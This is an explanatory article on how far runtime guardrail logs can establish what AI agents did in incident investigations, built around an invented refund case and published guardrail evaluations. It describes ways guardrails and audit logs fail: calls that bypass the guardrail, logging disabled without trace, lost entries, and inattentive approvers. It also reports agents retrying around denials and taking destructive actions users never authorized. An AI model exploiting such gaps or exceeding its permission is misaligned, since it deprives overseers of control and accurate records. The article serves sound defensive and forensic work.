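# What runtime guardrail logs can and cannot establish in AI incident investigations

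## What a guardrail log is and what an investigator asks of it

A guardrail log is a record of the decisions that a piece of safety software makes about an AI agent. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions through tools, with limited human direction. It might look up an order, pay a refund or send an email. Each request it makes to another program is a tool call. Many companies use a guardrail to check each call before it goes through, while the agent is running. The guardrail applies rules or a classifier (a model that sorts acceptable requests from suspect ones), then allows the call, denies it, or escalates it by holding it for a person. It logs each decision, with one entry per call. When an agent turns out to have paid the wrong customer or emailed the wrong file, those entries are an obvious place for an investigator, regulator or court to start. How reliable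 they are as evidence depends on what was recorded and when.

### One tool call, step by step

The language model inside an agent only produces text. To start a payment, for example, it writes the name of a tool and the call's arguments, which are the values to pass to the tool, such as an order number and an amount. The software around the model reads this text and turns it into a request.

The guardrail intercepts the request before it reaches the tool. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent failures that also tests guardrails against them, the guardrail receives the agent's current plan along with the proposed call and its arguments. It then passes the call, blocks it, or returns feedback so the agent can try again. If the retries run out, it blocks the call permanently and alerts a person, who receives the full interaction history. Guardrails check different things. The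 survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists possible checks before a risky call: whether the agent may use the tool, whether the user wanted the action, whether the arguments are well formed, whether sensitive arguments come from a trusted source, and whether the action breaks a policy. These checks can be quick. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for Aegis, a guardrail that scans the text inside the arguments for signs of risk and then applies the operator's rules.

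The log records the guardrail's decision. Running the call is a separate step, sometimes handled by a separate program. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a design in which the guardrail returns a permission but never sends the action itself. A second component, the connector, holds the credentials for the outside system and must obtain a current permission before it acts, so the "allow" for a payment exists before the payment is made. If the connector has to retry, it must get a new decision from the guardrail.

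Last, the request either changes something in the outside world or doesn't. A payment company can accept a refund, reject it, or pay it and then fail to send a confirmation. A guardrail that handles only the outgoing request has no information about which of these happened.

Products name these decisions differently, which makes their logs harder to compare. Aegis uses "pending" and *AgentWall* (2026), a guardrail for agents that run on a user's own computer, uses "ask". Both mean roughly what "escalate" means here. Some designs have more than the usual three decisions. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes six interventions, including modifying a call's arguments and rolling back an action already carried out. If a guardrail can rewrite arguments, the call that ran may differ from the call the model proposed, so an entry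 with only one set of arguments is ambiguous until the investigator finds out which set it is.

### The anatomy of an entry

The entry below comes from an invented case, a retailer whose support agent issues refunds.

| Field | Value in the invented entry | What the field holds |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 12 November 2026, 02:14:07 UTC | When the guardrail received the call |
| Call identifier | c-0731 | A label that other records of the same call can share |
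| Agent identity | support-agent, version 3.2 | Which agent asked, in which version |
| Tool | issue_refund | The program that the agent wanted to use |
| Arguments | order 58213; €240.00; original card | The values that fix what the call would do |
| Policy version | refunds-14 | The exact rules, thresholds and classifier in force |
| Decision | allow | Allow, deny or escalate; here the final decision |
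| Reason | above €200; approval received | The rule that produced the decision |
| Approver | J. Moreau, 02:15:40 | The person who said yes, and when |
| Result | payment service accepted the request, 02:15:42 | What came back from the tool |

Real entries are often less detailed. In a test session of 50 decisions run by AgentWall's developers, each entry in *AgentWall* records the time, the program in which the agent ran, the decision, the mechanism behind it (a policy or a rate limit) and the tool or command. A sample entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) is much more detailed. It identifies the session, the user, the underlying model and the agent's version, and describes the step of the agent's plan to which the call belonged. It also records the policy decision, the policy version and a fingerprint of the context on which the decision was based.

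The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, is developing a common minimum for what audit logs record. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues' *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (IETF, 2026), a draft from March, requires seven items in each audit event: the agent's authenticated identity, the person or system on whose behalf it acts, the tool or resource, the requested action with the decision on it, a time with a correlation identifier, any risk assessment that influenced the decision, and any later revocation with its cause. By September, a working group had adopted the draft and replaced it with a successor, which is still in progress and is not binding.

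That minimum omits the action's arguments, and *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) notes the same omission in the successor draft. This is a serious gap for a refund agent, because an investigator cannot check an entry that reads "issue refund, allowed", with no amount or order number, against a rule about amounts. Nian and colleagues give the same warning about a database log, which can be useless for reconstruction if it records that the agent made a query but omits the query itself and the data returned.

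The policy version matters because rules change. If the invented retailer raises its approval limit from €200 to €300 next week, a later reader of the entry needs to know which limit applied at 02:14. The reason field records why the guardrail made its decision, not why the agent made the request, though the two are easy to confuse. The agent's reason appears at best in the reasoning trace (the text a model writes while working out what to do), which guardrail logs need not contain.

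The approver field needs particular care, as two constructed examples from Zhao show. On 4 March an agent e-mails a document. The entry names a grant, meaning a permission from a separate authorization server, and that server's own log shows a user approving the same recipient and file three seconds before the time in the entry. On 6 March the agent e-mails another document to a press address, and the entry holds only a confirmation from the agent's own chat interface. Both entries carry the same user's name, but under the IETF draft an on-screen confirmation is not authorization by itself, and the deployment must tie it to a grant that somebody can verify. The name "J. Moreau" in the invented entry could be backed by such a grant or only by an on-screen confirmation.

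To record the result, the invented guardrail forwards each call to the tool and waits for the response before closing the entry. Other systems log the start and end of a call as separate events. Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions*, the documentation for an agent that manages cloud systems, describes one event when a tool starts and another when it ends, linked by a shared call identifier. Only the end event contains the tool's output, so a start event without a matching end event leaves the outcome unknown.

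### Three records of the same refund

The guardrail log is narrow. It may be accompanied by an activity log, a fuller record of every input and output of the agent and its components. The part of that log covering one run of the agent is a transcript. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines activity logs a little more loosely, as records of certain inputs and outputs, at whatever level of detail the purpose justifies. The log in Microsoft's documentation has nine types of event, including tool calls, each request to the language model, hand-offs between agents, and people's approvals or rejections. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to also capture reasoning traces, including the plans that the agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions.

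A company can run a guardrail without keeping either log. Chan and colleagues compare real-time monitoring to a chat filter that deletes a harmful message immediately without storing the conversation, and they note that some cloud providers sold language models this way to customers worried about confidentiality. An investigator should therefore not assume that a working guardrail kept a record.

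Investigators can also use the records of the systems on which the agent acted, such as the payment company's ledger, the shop's order database and the mail server's list of deliveries. These records are valuable because the agent doesn't write them. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that the user's system, the agent and the outside service each keep their own record, with the service recording the request as it arrived at its boundary, regardless of what the agent reported. The paper argues that an agent's record of itself can be useful but cannot alone give a third party proof that nobody can later deny. However, a ledger line that reads "payment executed" shows that money moved without linking the payment to the instruction or approval behind it. The sample entry includes a call identifier for this reason. Without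 a label that runs through all the records, somebody has to match them by time and amount.

In an example from Nian and colleagues, an auditor can see that an agent read customer records and sent an e-mail. The auditor cannot see that the agent first tried to send a different e-mail, ran into a policy check, changed the text, tried again and then got a person's approval. Without a record of these steps, the auditor cannot tell a clean run from one in which the agent retried and worked around the policy.

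### Debugging logs and audit evidence

Most software keeps logs so that developers can find out why something broke. Tallam contrasts these with evidence, which someone outside the team may have to rely on long afterwards. A debugging log is free text or loosely structured, programmers add entries wherever they think them useful, and nothing guarantees that it is complete, consistent or unaltered. An evidence record has a fixed set of fields, is created with every decision, and makes later changes detectable. It should also remain useful when only part of it survives, so that an auditor can at least set bounds on what the system did. In Tallam's view, labeling an ordinary log stream "compliance" does not make it evidence.

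Tallam writes the record of an action $a$ as

$$e(a) = \langle \Pi, D(a), C, R, \chi, \mu \rangle$$

$\Pi$ is the whole chain of people and agents through which authority for the action passed, whereas many logs include only the last one. $D(a)$ is the decision, and $C$ is the set of policy clauses that produced it. $R$ shows whether each system that had to enforce the decision did so. The identifiers in $\chi$ link the record to others from the same run, and $\mu$ is a cryptographic seal. Completeness here applies only to decisions, so a call that never reaches the guardrail leaves no record because it produces no decision.

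Logs kept for debugging may be deleted before an investigator needs them. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends keeping debugging logs for 7 to 14 days, operational logs for 30 to 90 days, and compliance logs for one to seven years. If a customer complains after three weeks, a company that follows this advice will already have deleted its debugging logs. AWS also lists logging only errors, and not successful operations, as a common mistake. Logging only errors is sensible for debugging, but it can leave an investigator with no record of the disputed calls, because the software counts a harmful payment that went through as a successful operation.

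### The invented case

The retailer's support agent can read orders, issue refunds and send e-mails. Refunds above €200 need a named person's approval. The retailer is the deployer, the company that uses the AI system in its own work, and the company that developed the system is the provider. During one eight-hour night, the guardrail log records 2,000 calls. The guardrail allowed 1,940 and denied 60. These totals count each call held for approval by its final decision.

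In the morning six refunds prove wrong. Four of them have an "allow" entry in the guardrail log. The other two have no entry.

By the usual definition this is an AI incident. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, give the wording of the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich democracies that coordinates economic policy. An AI incident is "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which an AI system, or several together, "directly or indirectly" cause harm, whether the source lies in their development, their use or a malfunction. Four kinds of harm count:

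- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- "harm to property, communities or the environment"

Money paid out in error fits most naturally under harm to property. The definition covers harm from "use" as well as malfunction, and it sets no minimum loss. If the retailer had caught the six refunds before any money left, the night's events would probably have been an AI hazard, the OECD's term for events that could plausibly lead to an incident. Legal duties to report have separate thresholds.

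An investigator first wants to know what happened. Accountants split this question into two checks, which Zhao borrows for agents. Occurrence is whether the recorded events took place, and completeness is whether the record contains every event that did. Here, the investigator needs to find out whether all 1,940 allowed calls ran and why two refunds have no entry. The guardrail may never have received those calls, it may have failed to write the entries, or someone may have removed them. A log's coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in it.

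The investigator must next determine whether the six refunds were permitted, by checking each one against the policy version in force at the time, including the €200 limit and the approval rule. Nian and colleagues insist that such a question has three possible answers: the action complied, it violated the policy, or the record is insufficient to decide. The third answer applies whenever the log does not capture a field that the rule depends on, however many events the log contains.

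To establish why the agent asked for those refunds, as opposed to whether it was allowed to have them, the investigator needs the transcript and whatever messages and documents the agent read before it made the calls. The investigator can't assign responsibility without at least part of this evidence. The retailer, the provider, the guardrail's supplier and anyone named in an approver field could all share responsibility, and Nian and colleagues warn that runtime records tend to capture the program that carried out an action more reliably than the chain of people and agents behind it.

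All of these answers depend on the integrity of the record, meaning that nobody has changed, removed or reordered entries since the guardrail wrote them. *AgentWall* calls its log a ground-truth record of what the agent did, on the grounds that the log does not rely on the AI program to write it. That addresses false entries from the program, but the retailer's own staff could also falsify entries, so the investigator also has to ask who could edit the file between the last call of the night and when somebody copied it.

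## Reading a single entry: what "allowed" and "denied" show

Entry c-0731 in the invented refund log shows only that in the early hours of 12 November this guardrail, running policy version refunds-14, returned "allow" for a €240 refund on order 58213. Even that depends on trusting the software that wrote the entry. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype that ties every decision to a fingerprint of the exact policy text and signs the result. The prototype doesn't authenticate the user identity, model identity or timestamps it receives from other software, and its signature doesn't prove that the policy code ran correctly. Most further conclusions about an "allow" or "deny" need evidence from other records.

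### What the guardrail received

A guardrail often bases its decision on less information than an outsider would assume. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier approves or blocks risky actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own explanations, which might sway it, or anything the tools returned. So if an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the job's number in a query or made it up. If the retailer's guardrail worked this way, its "allow" would be no evidence that order 58213 was the order the customer wrote about.

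Other classifiers leave different things unchecked. According to OpenAI's documentation, its moderation models, which developers can use to score text for harmful content, score the arguments and outputs of tool calls but not the tools' names or descriptions. A check can also return an error instead of scores. If an operator's software lets calls through when that happens, some of its "allow" entries will be for calls whose check was never completed.

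An "allow" can also come from a standing permission. Auto mode allows edits to files inside the user's project without consulting the classifier. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test of auto mode, found that 36.8% of 253 state-changing actions fell into this exempt group. The reason field should therefore distinguish calls the classifier passed from calls it never received.

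### Fixed rules and classifiers

Anyone with the text of refunds-14, the amount and the approval field can recheck the €200 rule. The amount, €240, is above the limit and an approval is present, so the rule gives "allow". If the log had "deny" for those inputs, either the guardrail or the record would be faulty. Beshane's prototype suits this kind of recheck because its rules always give the same answer to the same input. For privacy, though, it stores a fingerprint of the request, not the request itself, so an investigator has to get the original from somewhere else and confirm that it matches the fingerprint.

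A classifier's decision is harder to repeat. The classifier computes a score and the guardrail compares it with a threshold, so that it denies a call $x$ when

$$s_m(x) \ge t$$

where $m$ is the version of the model that produced the score and $t$ is the threshold. An entry that holds only "deny" omits all three quantities. OpenAI's moderation scores run from 0 to 1, and the company plans to keep upgrading the model behind them. It warns that policies built on the scores may need recalibration. A message that scored 0.78 in November might score 0.83 in January, on the other side of a threshold of 0.8, although neither the message nor the threshold had changed.

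Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this effect for probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. They set the threshold to flag about 1% of harmless prompts, then kept the probe and threshold fixed while the language model was updated. In the worst case, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The probe's ability to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones barely changed, so an operator who tracked only that measure would have missed the problem.

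The exact wording of the policy also matters when the classifier is a language model that reads the policy. In one example from *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), a model rated an agent's run unsafe under the original policy and again in three reruns, but rated the same run safe after the researchers moved an irrelevant exception to the front of the policy. A summary of the policy therefore can't replace the text in force at the time.

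Rerunning the same check on the same input can produce a different verdict, even when nothing has changed. *AURA-Eval* (2026) had three AI judges assess the same agent behavior three times each. A judge's three verdicts agreed on between 86.6% and 98.8% of samples, depending on the judge and the question. So a rerun that contradicts the log is weak evidence of tampering. To repeat a classifier's decision, an investigator needs the input, score, threshold, model version and full policy text, and the provider must still have that version of the model.

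### What "allow" leaves open

An allowed call may still be unsafe. The guardrail Aegis, for instance, allows calls that it rates as medium risk as well as low risk. More fundamentally, many guardrails judge the text of a call, while the harm depends on what the call does where it runs. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that clears old build files and recompiles a program. A file in each project defines what the command does, so it deletes only temporary files in one project but the source code and its history in another. In some of the paper's tasks, auto mode allowed exactly the command that the user had requested, and harm followed. One deployment tool overwrote a source file, and one database migration dropped three tables.

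A comparison of the affected system before and after the call would support "safe". Wu and colleagues built a guardrail, Caper, around such comparisons. For a refund, the investigator would use the order database and the payment ledger to check whether the customer had returned the goods and whether the retailer had already repaid the customer. The investigator would also need more than one log entry, because two refunds of €150 on the same order may each fall below the retailer's limit but together repay the customer twice. Goli (2026), in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, makes the general point that several permitted steps can combine into an outcome that nobody intended.

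An "allow" entry also doesn't establish that the user authorized the action. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its classifier had let through and found that, in most cases, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code) had not agreed to let it overwrite the code's history. To establish authorization, an investigator needs the user's own words from the transcript or a verifiable grant that covers the specific recipient and amount.

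No field in the entry can establish whether the action was lawful, because the guardrail applies the operator's policy, which may itself break consumer or privacy law. Someone has to compare the policy and the facts of the transaction with the law.

Finally, "allow" doesn't show that the call took full effect. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a guardrail that checks individual file and network requests while a tool is running. If it denies a request, that request fails with a permission error, but the tool may keep running, so a single tool call can partly succeed. In the invented entry, the payment service accepted the request, and the payment company's ledger would show whether the money then moved.

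### What "deny" leaves open

Guardrails deny many legitimate calls, so a denial does not prove that the agent attempted something wrong. *StepGuard* (2026) includes a manual review of 307 false alarms by one guardrail, 134 of which (43.6%) were harmless uses of sensitive tools. A support agent issuing a routine refund could trigger this kind of error, because a refund tool is sensitive. *ToolSafe* (2026) reports that many guardrail models also label harmless calls unsafe when an attacker's instructions appear anywhere in the interaction history.

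Some denials don't concern harm. The checker in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) blocks a call if its tool isn't in the plan for the task, or if the agent makes the call before completing an earlier step. Under such a rule, an agent that tried to issue a refund before looking up the order would get a "deny". Rate limits produce denials too. Denials are common in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that at Gusto, a company using auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May contained a denial.

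To tell whether the agent attempted something wrong or the guardrail raised a false alarm, the investigator needs the rule that fired, the user's request and the transcript leading up to the call. Even a correct denial does not show why the agent made the call.

A denial doesn't necessarily end the attempt either. Auto mode returns the denial to the agent with a reason and an instruction to find a safer path. It stops and turns to a person only after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) gave an agent two chances to revise a blocked action, across 45 computer tasks that each contained a hidden hazard. The agent completed 37.8% of the tasks unsafely without a guardrail and 33.3% with the best guardrail tested. That guardrail made one unsafe run safe and halted another unsafe run, but it also halted a run that had succeeded safely without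 it.

After a denied refund, an investigator should check the rest of the run for later calls on the same order, including calls to other tools, and check the payment ledger for the same customer. Goli argues that a blocked request should not quietly turn into a search for another route, and that any such change should be visible. Such a change is very hard to see in a log whose entries have no session identifier.

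Some guardrails run a call before denying it. Caper executes each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, examines the effects, and restores the earlier state if it blocks the command. Wu and colleagues note that this can't undo effects that leave the isolated environment, such as a message to a remote service, so they disabled its network access. When a guardrail of this type logs "denied", the investigator has to check that no effects left the isolated environment.

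### Measured error rates

Some entries record mistakes by the guardrail. In the original evaluation of Aegis, reported in *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026), the guardrail blocked all 48 attacks in a curated suite but also wrongly stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 consecutive calls on a local installation, and 99% of calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds. Calls held for human review take as long as the reviewer needs to decide.

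The 48 out of 48 result is less informative than it looks because the researchers derived the attacks from documented techniques, and Aegis works by matching text against patterns for known techniques. They acknowledge that it may miss new variants. The 48 were not a random sample of real attacks, and even if they had been, a perfect score would be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 6%. The larger problem for the retailer is that a properly formed refund to the wrong customer contains no attack text for Aegis to find.

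The 1.2% false-alarm rate has a similar weakness. All six false alarms were legitimate database queries that used the word "OR" in a way that resembled an attack. The rate would rise with how often a company's agents write such queries, and might be close to zero if they never do.

Tests of other guardrails show how much the choice of cases matters. The last three rows of this table all concern auto mode.

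| Source | Harmful actions tested | Missed | Harmless actions tested | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 48 curated attacks | 0% | 500 calls | 1.2% |
| Anthropic, launch tests | 52 real actions beyond what users wanted | 17% | 10,000 real calls | 0.4% |
| Ji and colleagues | harmful ones among 160 actions on ambiguous tasks | 70.3% | the rest of the 160 | 31.9% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 1,053 showings of a dangerous command | 11% | none reported | n/a |

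The miss rate for one product ranges from 11% to 70%. Changes to the classifier between tests may explain part of that range, but Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their results and Anthropic's launch figures to a different workload. They chose tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. Anthropic's 17% miss rate is based on only 52 actions, so with sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%.

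Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan found the same dependence within a single test. Their best guardrail classified 79.9% of 324 human-labeled actions correctly. It made no errors on the 49 actions from ordinary task runs but did much worse on actions from the tasks with hidden hazards. An incident investigation is likely to concern the harder cases, so a guardrail's average accuracy will often overstate how well it classifies them.

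### Applying error rates to the night's log

Suppose that 40 of the retailer's 2,000 logged calls should have been stopped, and that the guardrail catches 90% of such calls and wrongly blocks 1.2% of the rest. The 1.2% comes from Aegis, and the 90% is an assumption. Both rates cover the guardrail and its human approvers together, because the log counts held calls by their final decision. The guardrail then correctly denies 36 calls and wrongly denies about 24 of the 1,960 good ones. Of the 60 denials, 40% are false alarms, and 4 bad calls remain among the 1,940 "allow" entries.

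In general, if $b$ is the share of calls that are bad, $s$ the share of bad calls that the guardrail catches and $f$ the share of good calls that it wrongly blocks, the chance that a denied call was bad is

$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{deny}) = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

The answer depends heavily on $b$. If the same guardrail sees fewer bad calls, it still produces about 24 false alarms but makes fewer correct denials.

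| Bad calls in 2,000 | Correctly denied | False alarms | Share of denials that are correct | Bad calls expected under "allow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 180 | 22 | 89% | 20 |
| 40 | 36 | 24 | 60% | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 24 | 27% | 1 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 24 | 13% | 0.4 |

If only 4 calls in 2,000 are bad, about seven of every eight denials are false alarms, even though the guardrail is no worse than before. An investigator who counts every denial as a bad call would therefore overstate the agent's misconduct, especially in deployments where bad calls are rare.

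Working backwards from the log is tempting, since the investigator knows that there were 60 denials. With $D$ denials among $N$ calls, the estimated number of bad calls is

$$B = \frac{D - fN}{s - f}$$

which gives about 40 for the retailer. But the estimate is fragile. Six false alarms in 500 calls are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.55% to 2.6%, and over that range the same 60 denials imply anything from about 55 bad calls down to 9. The retailer would need to measure the false-alarm rate on its own traffic, by having people review a sample of denied and allowed calls.

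These are averages, and the reason field can give a better estimate for a particular entry. A denial under the €200 rule because the approval field was empty is almost certainly a correct application of the rule. A denial because a classifier scored a customer's message as suspicious is much more doubtful. Four of the six wrong refunds have "allow" entries, which matches the predicted number of missed bad calls, but the match proves little because these are only the wrong refunds that somebody had noticed by morning. If the guardrail missed 17% of bad calls instead of 10%, about 7 of the 40 bad calls would be under "allow". At the 70.3% that Ji and colleagues measured, about 28 would be.

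### What a recorded approval shows

An "escalate" entry shows that the guardrail held the call for a person to decide. The trigger may be the call itself, as with refunds above €200 or calls that Aegis rates as high risk, or the history of the run, as when auto mode prompts the user after repeated denials. If the entry records only the final "allow", it doesn't show that a person made the decision rather than the guardrail.

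The entry does not show whether that person understood what they were approving. In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers and told them it was a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had already handled 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

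Anthropic used these results to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in human review looking poor. The testers may have been less careful because they were working in a test environment, with none of their own code at risk. Still, the commands were clearly dangerous, and the artificial setting alone doesn't easily explain such a steep decline over a session.

Data from ordinary use suggest the same, though less conclusively. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, but this doesn't by itself show carelessness, because most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. The same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they evidently do object to some kinds of request, though plans may also give them more to disagree with.

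The information a reviewer had matters as much as how carefully they checked it. In Aegis, the agent pauses and the reviewer sees the tool's name, its full arguments and the risk signals, then clicks to allow or block the call. For a refund, the arguments would be an order number and an amount. A reviewer with only those could confirm that €240 was above the limit, but not that the customer was owed anything.

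In the invented entry, J. Moreau approved the refund 93 seconds after the guardrail received the call. That interval includes any time the request waited before Moreau opened it, so Moreau spent at most 93 seconds reading it. To judge whether the approval was informed, an investigator would want a copy of the screen Moreau saw and the time it opened. The investigator would also want to know how many requests Moreau had already handled that night and how many of those Moreau had refused. Whatever its legal weight, an approval that followed seventy others in an hour would be poor evidence that anyone checked this refund.

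## Securing the records and checking for gaps

Many of the records that explain an "allow" or a "deny" are scheduled for deletion, so an investigator should secure them before analyzing anything. The next step is to check whether the guardrail log is complete. This usually requires other evidence, because a missing entry often leaves no trace in the log.

### The first steps

An investigator starts by listing every system that may hold a record. For the invented retailer, these are the guardrail log, the transcripts, the tool in which J. Moreau approved refunds, the payment processor's ledger, the order database, the mail server and whatever the model's provider keeps. Companies can prepare much of this list in advance. Industry guidance in the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) recommends a complete inventory of the models in production and their owners.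 Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to determine what a report on a compromised agent needs. Their list includes reads and writes to the agent's memory, the versions of its tools, and its messages to other agents. Agents assemble tools and data sources while they run, so the combination behind an incident may never have existed during testing.

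The list should also cover the feeds that carry records from one system to another. *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You* (Graslie, 2026) describes five places where settings control the logging of Microsoft's office software. If one subscription lapses, audit records for Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot silently stop arriving. One default table holds roughly 40% of the activity in the main audit log, and nothing in the table shows that the rest is missing. An investigator who used only the company's security dashboard could miss most of the evidence.

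The next step is to stop automatic deletion, beginning with the records that expire soonest, such as debugging logs, which may last only a week or two. Microsoft keeps audit logs of other companies' AI applications for 180 days, but only for customers who have turned on a paid feature. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that even a six-month minimum may expire before anyone recognizes a compromise that an attacker built up slowly. The retailer can suspend its own deletion, but it has to ask the payment processor and the model's provider to preserve their records, and providers' retention terms differ.

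The investigator then copies the logs and the configuration that produced them. Copying them can conflict with the effort to stop the harm. The coalition's containment steps include disabling tools, returning to an earlier model and adding stricter filters, which are sensible but replace the versions an investigator needs to recheck a decision. The copy should therefore include the text of refunds-14, the thresholds, the classifier version, the agent's instructions and tool list, and the logging settings. A fingerprint of each copy makes later changes detectable, but it can't rule out changes made before the copying.

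Finally, the investigator notes how far each system's clock differs from a reference clock. Suppose the processor's ledger records the invented €240 refund at 02:15:09, 31 seconds before Moreau approved it at 02:15:40. The guardrail log shows that the payment service accepted the request at 02:15:42, 33 seconds after the ledger's time. If the night's other matched refunds show the same 33-second difference, the processor's clock was probably slow. The investigator should compare matches from the beginning and end of the night, because clocks drift.

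### How entries go missing

Calls that bypass the guardrail leave no entry in its log. The agent may have another route to the same result, such as a command line or a second tool that triggers refunds. Beshane explicitly excludes such bypasses from the prototype's guarantees. An action in an outside system with no matching log entry is the sign of a bypass. To find the route, the investigator can list every credential that can issue a refund and every program or person that holds one.

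Logging can also be off while enforcement continues. Solace's *Managing Audit and Compliance*, the documentation for a platform that runs agents, describes a setting that turns off audit logging but leaves the access rules in force. A setting in the program's environment overrides the one in its configuration file, so a file that reads "enabled" doesn't prove that logging was on. The investigator should check the ordinary operational log, where the program records that audit logging is disabled.

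Filtering logs by severity can cause a more selective loss. Solace's software logs a refused tool call as a warning but a permitted one at the "debug" level, which operators often discard to save space. An operator who does this would lose the records of permitted calls but keep those of refused ones. A separate event for each finished call would still show that the tool ran, but not its arguments, which Solace omits to keep personal data out of its audit records.

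Switching off logging doesn't always leave a log entry, though it should. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Datadog Security Labs, 2026) describes a test of Microsoft's tool for building agents. The researchers created a test agent, changed its settings, waited 24 hours and compared the log with Microsoft's list of documented events. Four kinds of change were missing from the log, including removing the agent's login requirement and turning off its conversation logging. Someone could have made both changes, published the agent and extracted its data anonymously, leaving no record of the changes or the conversation.

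Microsoft fixed all four by October 2025, but in November the researchers found two of them missing again. As of March 2026, those two still appeared inconsistently, and Microsoft's engineers said they couldn't reproduce the problem. An investigator can run the same kind of test on a guardrail, but it will show only what the software logs on the day of the test.

Some entries are lost before they reach durable storage. If a guardrail returns its decision before saving the entry, a crash in between can let a payment go through with no record of its approval. Beshane measured how much waiting for storage slows decisions on an Apple M4 Pro processor with four parallel workers. The median time per decision rose from about 0.14 to 16 milliseconds, and capacity fell from about 27,000 decisions a second to about 240. That slowdown matters for a very busy service, but the invented retailer's guardrail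 handled only about one call every 14 seconds and could easily have waited.

Numbered entries reveal some of these losses. When Beshane's prototype restarts, it rejects a log with a gap in its numbering. But if a crash destroys the last few entries and the counter resumes from the last saved entry, there is no gap, and the loss would show only in an outside record or in the signed receipts that the prototype issues for its decisions, if the calling software kept them. Each time Solace restarts, it gets a new random process identifier and its counter returns to 1, so the investigator has to check each process separately and compare its last entries with other records.

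Entries can also disappear without a crash. Jing (2026), *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, measured silent losses of 9.66% of records when two programs wrote to a log at once, and 31.32% when eight did. If several copies of the retailer's guardrail shared one file, simultaneous writing would be a plausible cause of scattered gaps.

Some systems deliberately sample runs or truncate fields to save storage. If a system keeps one run in ten, its totals will consistently be about a tenth of those in outside records, and its configuration should state the sampling rate. Truncated fields tend to stop at the same length, and the text missing from a long e-mail or database query may be what is in dispute.

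The log may not label retries or work passed to sub-agents. If a connector times out and resends a refund without requesting a new decision, the log has one entry but the ledger has two payments. If a support agent delegates the refund to a second agent, the entry may name only the second. Nian and colleagues point out that a record showing no retry is ambiguous, because either no retry happened or the software doesn't record retries. Explicit markers at the start and end of each phase might resolve the ambiguity, but Nian and colleagues treat this as an open problem.

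### The Copilot audit gap

In 2025 a fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office documents, caused its audit records to omit files that Copilot had accessed. According to Microsoft's documentation, each interaction has a record with a field that lists the files Copilot accessed to produce its answer. Zack Korman noticed that the records were unreliable on 4 July, while testing a product that relied on them.

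According to *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Korman's account for Pistachio, a user only had to ask Copilot to summarize a file without linking to it, and the log wouldn't show that Copilot had read the file. An employee about to join a competitor could have used this to read documents undetected. The logging failure also happened by accident, which is how Korman found it.

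Korman describes the log as empty in such cases. heise online's *AI assistant* refers to an empty log entry, and Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes an audit event that lacked the file's name. If the latter two are right, a count of interactions would have looked complete.

By Korman's account, Microsoft began reproducing the fault on 7 July, and Copilot's behavior had changed by 10 July. Microsoft scheduled the full fix for 17 August. It declined to assign a CVE, an identifier in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities, at first because customers didn't need to do anything to receive the fix. When Korman objected that this contradicted Microsoft's published policy, the company replied that it had rated the fault "important", not "critical". On 14 August it told Korman that it had no plans to disclose the problem. Michael Bargury, the technology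 chief of another security company, had already demonstrated the fault at a conference in August 2024.

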